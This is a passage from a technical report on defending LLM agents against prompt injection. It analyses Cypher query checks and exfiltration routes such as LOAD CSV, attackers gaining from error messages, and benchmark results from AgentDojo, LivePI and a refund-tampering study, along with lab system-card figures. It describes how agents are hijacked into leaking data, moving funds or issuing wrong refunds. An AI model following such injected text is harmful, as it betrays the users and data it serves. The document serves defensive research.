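CYGNET raised no false alarms on the other 772 queries, but those queries came from the same templates as the broken ones. A better test used 683 valid queries written by other people, and CYGNET flagged 39 of them (5.7%). All 39 used newer Cypher syntax that its parser doesn't support. CYGNET is designed to accept a query if its own parser fails but Neo4j can plan it, and Tomczak writes that no valid query was wrongly rejected. He doesn't explain how that fits with the 39 flags. A company that uses recent Cypher should test CYGNET on its own queries first.

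The bottom row of the table matters most for security. If a worker asks for a customer's name and an injection changes `c.name` to `c.email`, the altered query is as well formed as the original, because both properties exist on `Customer`. CYGNET caught none of the 63 swaps of this kind. Tomczak calls them structurally undetectable, because which property is right depends only on what the user intended.

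CYGNET checks for malformed queries, but an attacker's query can be well formed. It has error categories for bad syntax, unknown names, wrong types, broken constraints and excessive cost, but none for a valid query that destroys data. Query B has valid syntax and uses only names that exist. CYGNET would probably run it on the mirror graph, undo the deletion and, unless the cost limit stopped it, pass it to the real database. To prevent that, a company would have to add a read-only check or connect CYGNET to an account that can't write.

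Running a query as a test, unlike planning it, can also send a web request. Undoing the query's changes restores the mirror graph but can't take back the request. If a query contains `LOAD CSV`, the mirror server may contact the attacker's address while CYGNET is still checking the query. The mirror's invented values are worthless to an attacker, but the request might reach an internal service that outsiders can't reach. The company should therefore block outgoing connections from both the mirror server and the real one.

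Checks for malformed queries also catch less as models improve. Tomczak had five Google models answer 2,348 questions from CypherBench, an existing text-to-Cypher test. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 85.3% correctly, and only 0.6% of its queries failed to run, so nearly all its errors were valid queries that returned the wrong data. CYGNET's checks and repairs left Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy almost unchanged, and the largest improvement for any model was 1.35 percentage points. If a capable model follows an injected instruction, its harmful query will probably be valid Cypher too.

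Neither Tomczak nor Ranganath and Raghavendra tested injected or deliberately harmful queries. CYGNET's 100% score for broken syntax and PIPE-Cypher's 100% score for read-only queries therefore don't measure how many attacks these systems would stop.

### What happens after a refusal

When a program rejects a query, the worker gets no answer. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that leads the model to write a forbidden query whenever it reads a certain ticket. The check would protect the data, but workers might be unable to get a summary of the morning's tickets. Query rewriting, which Pedro and colleagues tested on SQL, at least returns the rows the user is allowed to see.

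Most systems therefore return the reason for a refusal to the model and let it try again. CYGNET gives the position of a syntax error or suggests a similar name. In one of Tomczak's examples, a query uses the label `Smaple`, and the error message suggests `Sample` and lists the other labels. A language model then rewrites the query, up to three times. With the best of five ways of presenting the error, different models repaired between 81% and 95% of 98 broken queries. A repair counted as successful if the new query passed the checks, whether or not it answered the question.

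A message that gives the correct name works well for accidental mistakes. If an injection produced the query, though, the same message helps the attacker. An attacker who wrongly guessed that the label was `Client` would get the correct name, `Customer`, and a model would rewrite the query to use it.

A host could explain a spelling mistake in full, but refuse a forbidden operation without suggesting an alternative and record the attempt. If an agent attempted several forbidden queries soon after reading a ticket, that would be good evidence that something is wrong with the ticket. David C's advice to monitor failed tool calls applies here.

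### Limiting the cost

Some valid queries need so much computation that they make the database unusable. One such query stalled an agent in Wang and colleagues' tests. CYGNET tries to catch these queries before they run by checking the planner's estimate of how many rows each step will produce. In Tomczak's example, a query pairs every actor with every film, producing an estimated 2.4 million rows. This exceeds the limit of 100,000, so CYGNET rejects the query and suggests adding a relationship between the actor and the film.

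Tomczak compared the query planner's row estimates with the actual row counts for 300 queries on a film database with 28,863 nodes. The planner was exactly right for the typical query, but its accuracy depended heavily on the type of query.

| Type of query | Median estimate divided by actual rows | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple match, or a count or other total | 1 | 100% |
| One relationship | 1 | 100% |
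| Several relationships, with a fixed limit | 3 | 94% |
| Filter on a property's value | 39 | 32% |
| Path of unlimited length | More than 1 million | 33% |

An overestimate doesn't harm the database, but it can block a legitimate question. Query A filters on a property's value, so a very strict limit might block it by mistake. The planner also correctly estimated the pairing queries that finished. Eleven of the 20 hit the test's 30-second time limit, which shows why it is useful to reject them before they run.

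A cost limit isn't much use against theft. Query C returns 10,000 rows, far below the limit in Tomczak's example. Query B would also pass unless customers had filed around 90,000 tickets, because deleting a small graph takes little work. The company could lower the limit to 1,000 rows, but then the assistant couldn't count last year's tickets, because the database has to go through all of them to do so.

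Other limits take effect once a query is running. The Neo4j Labs connector, for example, stops queries that take too long and cuts off long results. If it returned only the first 100 rows of query C, the attacker would get 100 email addresses instead of 10,000, though further queries could fetch more. Cutting off the result doesn't help if the query itself sends the addresses out through `LOAD CSV`.

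### Fixed query templates

The company could also replace `run_cypher` with a set of narrow tools, like the ticket-status tool described earlier. Each is a fixed query template, for which the model supplies only the values:

```
ticket_status(id)
  MATCH (t:Ticket {id: $id})
  RETURN t.status

same_customer(id)
  MATCH (:Ticket {id: $id})<-[:FILED]-(:Customer)-[:FILED]->(t:Ticket)
  RETURN t.id, t.status
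```

The second template finds the other tickets from the same customer. Both take the ticket number as a parameter. Queries B and C aren't available because no developer wrote a template for them. The gaps in Langroid's checks wouldn't matter, since there is no generated query to check.

An injection can still change the value that goes into a template. This matters most when the template changes a customer's address or returns their payment history. Those templates need a rule about where the value comes from, like the argument checks in ToolFence.

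For questions that no template covers, Google's *neo4j-execute-cypher* describes a tool that runs any Cypher query. The tool's optional read-only setting blocks writes but, like the other read-only checks, would let query C through.

A company can use templates for common questions and a general query tool for the rest. The model shouldn't decide when to switch, because an attacker could inject a false claim that no template fits. The host could leave the general tool out of most sessions, or ask the worker to approve each model-written query. If the templates cover most questions, the requests should be rare enough for workers to read them. Developers could also use the approved queries to decide which templates to add next.

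## How are tool-call defences tested, and what have the tests shown?

To test a defence, researchers give an agent a set of legitimate tasks, plant injections in the text it will read, and count how often the attacker succeeds. They also have to check that the agent can still complete the legitimate tasks.

### What the tests measure

Most studies report some version of three rates, which *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) defines like this:

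```
attack success rate    = attacked runs that achieve the attacker's goal / all attacked runs
utility under attack   = attacked runs that complete the user's task / all attacked runs
utility without attack = ordinary runs that complete the user's task / all ordinary runs
```

One run can count towards both of the first two rates. For example, an assistant might email out the customer list, as the attacker wanted, and then write a good summary of the morning's tickets for the worker.

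Some studies also count the legitimate calls that a defence blocks and measure the extra time or money it requires. Running time depends partly on the network and on how busy the model's provider is, so researchers often count tokens instead.

The attack success rate means little by itself. If the support company's host software refused every tool call, no ticket could cause an email, and the attack success rate would be 0%. But the assistant couldn't look up a ticket either, so utility would be close to zero and every legitimate call would be wrongly blocked. Some real results come fairly close to this. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on their own set of tasks and found that 1.3% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without CaMeL.

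A weak model can look secure because it makes too many errors to carry out an attack. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, attacks on models without defences succeeded 4.02% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.71% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller model also completed only 34.42% of ordinary tasks, compared with 55.07% for the larger one. At least 19% of the smaller model's tool calls produced errors, and many of its runs broke down before the attack could do damage.

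Studies also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues count any unauthorised effect, even on a single response. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts only unauthorised effects outside the agent, such as a sent email or a changed permission. Under that rule, an injection that made the support assistant run query C and then stop would count as a failed attack, even though it put 10,000 email addresses in the model's context.

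### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later tests. One of them, InjecAgent, tests single tool calls by giving the agent a tool result that contains an injection and recording whether the agent then takes a harmful action or gives away private data.

AgentDojo, the simulated environment used for many of the results above, lets the agent take many steps and tracks their effects, so a payment changes the account balance. Separate checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

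AgentDojo results are only partly comparable across studies because the test cases differ, and both the model and the wording of the attack affect the result. Lee and colleagues used 949 combinations of task and goal. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* used 882, each with four wordings of the attacker's request, for 3,528 attacks in total. In that study and those of Progent and ToolFence, AgentDojo attacks succeeded about 16% to 40% of the time on the main models when no defence was used.

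The older benchmarks also favour certain defences. Their attacks mostly tell the agent to do something unrelated to the user's request, so a program that looks for unrelated calls will catch many of them. An agent can also often plan an AgentDojo task from the request alone. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, has 141 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that depend more on what the agent finds along the way.

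### LivePI: real accounts and a real server

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the tests in *LivePI* on a live system instead of in a simulation. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's files, messages and accounts, on a rented server. They gave it a browser, test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. When an attack seemed to work, they could check whether an email had gone out or money had moved.

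The benchmark has 169 cases, which combine seven channels, 12 attack techniques and five goals. The goals are to steal wallet information, turn off the firewall, run the attacker's script, forward a summary of the inbox, and transfer cryptocurrency. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no added defence.

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
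|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Documents on the server | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

Every group-chat attack worked on every model, which suggests the problem was outside the models. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it gave messages from other group members the role "user", the same role it gave its owner's requests, while tool results had a separate role. A stranger in the group could therefore give the agent orders, even without permission to message it privately.

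The totals depend heavily on how many cases each channel has. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them group chats. If the five rows counted equally, its total failure rate would be 30.4% instead of 10.7%. A company whose agent reads email but no group chats would learn more from the email row than from either total.

Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. The first searches incoming text for known signs of injection before the model reads it. The second checks each proposed call before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. This second layer uses fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules take into account the tool, the arguments, the likely effect of the call, anything the first layer detected, and whether the session has already handled untrusted text. Seven of the rules were written for this setup, for instance to protect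 the wallet's credentials.

The defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0% with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model it was tested with. A separate test for wrongly blocked calls used 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench. The defence held eight of the 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

Both results make the defence look a little better than it is. The researchers acknowledge that they fitted the rules to the attacks they were going to run. The 0% figure also counts calls awaiting review as stopped attacks, although a tired reviewer might approve them. The nine interruptions affected 1% of calls, but could have affected as many as 7% of tasks if each occurred in a different task. The interruption rate might be higher in an office where agents regularly access sensitive resources, because the seven special rules didn't apply to many of the tools in PinchBench.

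### What can a test with no successful attacks prove?

No successes in 169 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
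p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For the defended LivePI run, the limit is 3/169, or about 1.8%. Now suppose an agent with the same defence reads 10,000 planted texts:

```
10,000 × 3/169 ≈ 178
```

The test is therefore compatible with as many as 178 successful attacks in 10,000 planted texts. The true number could also be zero, since 1.8% is only an upper limit. To lower that limit to one success in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Even then, if the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 planted texts.

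The assumption of independence is generous here. Of the 169 cases, 150 use the same ten techniques across different channels and goals, and a defence that recognises one technique in an email will probably recognise it in a document. In the extreme case where only the technique mattered, the test would amount to 12 attempts and the limit would be about 22%. (With so few attempts, 3/n is too rough, so this figure comes from the first line of the derivation.)

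The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Testing with a fixed set of attacks overstates a defence's robustness because real attackers adapt to whatever stops them.

### Attacks that tamper with the user's task

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for attacks that leave the agent working on the user's task but change the result. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the marketplace's order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence uses a false claim to justify a refund of $1,074.99. In this example of within-tool hijacking, the call to the refund tool looks normal because the agent is supposed to issue a refund, and only the amount is wrong.

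Such an attack could be a false statement about what the order record authorises, with no instruction in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore define an injection as planted text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer has no authority over the refund amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false reason would be misinformation but not an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for it.

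The benchmark has 90 cases, divided among an office assistant, an agent that maintains open-source code, and the marketplace agent. Claude Code drafted the cases, and the researchers revised them. The benchmark has 1,433 attacks in total, with multiple versions for each case that seek the same outcome but target different beliefs, such as what the agent should do, which rule applies, or what is currently true.

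The tests covered five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. With no defence, attack success rates ranged from 11.1% on Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek. The table gives the average percentages across all five models.

| Defence | What it does | All attacks | Attacks on the agent's goal | False claims about current facts | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
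| None | | 17.0 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as outside text | 15.6 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 98.7 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each result | 10.4 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes conflicting instructions from results | 6.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| DRIFT, complete | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 88.9 |
| ARGUS | Requires trustworthy evidence for calls that change something | 9.8 | 8.1 | 12.3 | 78.9 |
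| Progent | Checks calls against a generated policy | 15.4 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| CaMeL | Requires important arguments to come from trusted fields | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, Progent stopped nearly all the attacks. Here it barely reduced the number of successful attacks, and the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks. In a closer look at GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, Progent blocked only eight of the 116 harmful calls the agents proposed, all because they broke a condition on an argument. The list of permitted tools blocked none, because the attacks used tools that the task needed.

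On the same two models, DRIFT's filter completely removed 78% to 85% of attacks that set the agent a new goal, but only 26% to 34% of false claims about the facts or about what a record meant. A wrong amount in a buyer's evidence reads like any other evidence, so a filter that looks for instructions can easily miss it.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but its rules also blocked many legitimate values. Most of the test tasks need values that the agent can find only while working. Zhang and colleagues wrote those rules and decided which fields to trust, so another team's version might have completed more tasks or let more attacks through.

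It is unclear whether the benchmark makes attacks look too easy or too hard. Each request states which source should settle the disputed question, which real users rarely do, so agents may do worse in practice. On the other hand, the researchers paired every attack with a task that led the agent to the right decision, which an actual buyer can't arrange.

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important tool-call argument only from a source with the authority to set it. ToolFence has rules of this kind but wasn't among the seven defences they tested.

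### Separating the cause of a call from permission to make it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* introduced a defence called SARA in August 2026. It addresses the problem Ahad and colleagues raised about causal checks, which is that retrieved text often legitimately influences what an agent does. SARA lets the text influence what the agent proposes but doesn't let it expand the agent's permissions.

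Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result contains the report's file number, along with a request to send a copy to an outside address. SARA handles this as follows:

1. It turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients. Here the contract permits sending the report to Alice.
2. A language model that can't see the user's request reads each tool result and notes any action the text urges, with the arguments it proposes. It records the outside address as a proposed recipient. SARA keeps this record until the task ends.
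3. Once any text has urged an action, every later call with a real effect has to pass a full review. The call must fit the contract, depend on things that earlier permitted calls found, and have a proper source for each argument.
4. The agent can send the report to Alice, because the file number came from a permitted search. It can't send a copy to the outside address, because nothing in the user's request supports that recipient.

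An attacker might try to get around the last check by making the address appear again in a later, harmless-looking result. To prevent this, if an argument first appeared as part of an urged action, SARA doesn't accept it just because it appears again, but does accept it if the user's request supports it.

The main tests used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table compares SARA with CaMeL, the strictest of the other defences tested. All figures are percentages, and utility is measured without an attack.

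| Model and benchmark | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | SARA | Utility: no defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 72.46 | 40.94 | 66.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 65.01 | 25.30 | 56.03 |
| Gemini, AgentDojo | 33.28 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 87.68 | 71.74 | 81.16 |
| Gemini, AgentDyn | 30.91 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 78.96 | 49.41 | 67.14 |

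CaMeL let through slightly fewer attacks in three of the four settings, but SARA kept far more of the agent's utility. Both lost more utility on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, as one would expect if tasks that depend on retrieved information are harder to authorise. CaMeL's loss also varied a lot with the model, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about it.

In attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, the agent and SARA's checks together used 1.91 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent on AgentDojo, and 2.21 times as many on AgentDyn. Part of the increase comes from the agent looking for another way to do the task after a refusal.

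The researchers also removed SARA's parts one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDojo:

| Version | Attack success (%) | Utility under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SARA | 0.06 | 63.44 |
| No record of urged actions | 3.37 | 62.05 |
| No power to refuse a call over its arguments | 2.49 | 64.54 |
| No rule about repeated values | 0.65 | 64.80 |
| No history of permitted calls | 0.00 | 53.49 |

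The lower attack success rate in the last row is again not an improvement, because SARA refused more calls of every kind. Without a history, it could not recognise legitimate values such as file numbers.

These results are limited because the attacks used only four fixed wordings, all from earlier research, and because SARA starts its full review only after some text has urged an action. A false statement about a refund amount doesn't urge any action, so a call based on it might never reach that review. The researchers place attacks that rely only on false data outside SARA's scope, and they didn't test SARA on the task-tampering benchmark.

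### What the laboratories report about their own models

AI companies publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests. In one, an internal test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other test, from the security firm Gray Swan, uses 1,810 attacks collected in public competitions in 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The card estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at the same scenario succeeds at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the more useful number for the support company because an attacker can keep trying by filing more tickets.

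Anthropic also used a Gray Swan test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results for Claude Opus 5 and several competitors.

| Model | Test | Published by | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal test, per attempt | OpenAI | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test, per attempt | OpenAI | 0.21 |
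| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | OpenAI | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | OpenAI | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Anthropic | 20.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Anthropic | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Anthropic | 2.0 |

Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, but their scores of 2.0% and 8.5% don't establish that, because they come from different companies' figures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one company's figures and 27.0% in the other's, a larger gap than the one between Astra and Opus 5. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, versions of the model or safeguards. Comparisons within one company's results, such as Astra against its predecessor, are more reliable.

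Single-attempt success rates are also poor predictors of how often repeated attacks succeed. Opus 5's rate for one attempt was 0.2%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, attacks would succeed in about 3.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 2.0%. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the successes cluster in them. A company whose agent resembles one of the easier scenarios would face a higher risk than either average suggests.

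OpenAI's internal test also has the weakness that it uses GPT-Red, the same automated attacker OpenAI trains its models against, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in particular. The internal test and Gray Swan's test rank OpenAI's models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports internal attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Sol the least resistant of the three. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier on Security quotes, Sol is the most resistant. TechRepublic also cautions that the internal percentages aren't the probability of a breach in a live product.

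Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 3/129, or 2.3%, which would allow about 233 successes in 10,000 planted texts. Repeated attempts at each scenario would add some evidence, but they wouldn't be independent.

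The tests change from one card to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to be informative.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of test, as another part of the Astra card shows. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where planted messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI classes this as a test of communication between agents, not prompt injection, and revised it repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. Astra never followed the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, although it resisted 96.23% of the attacks in the internal injection test.
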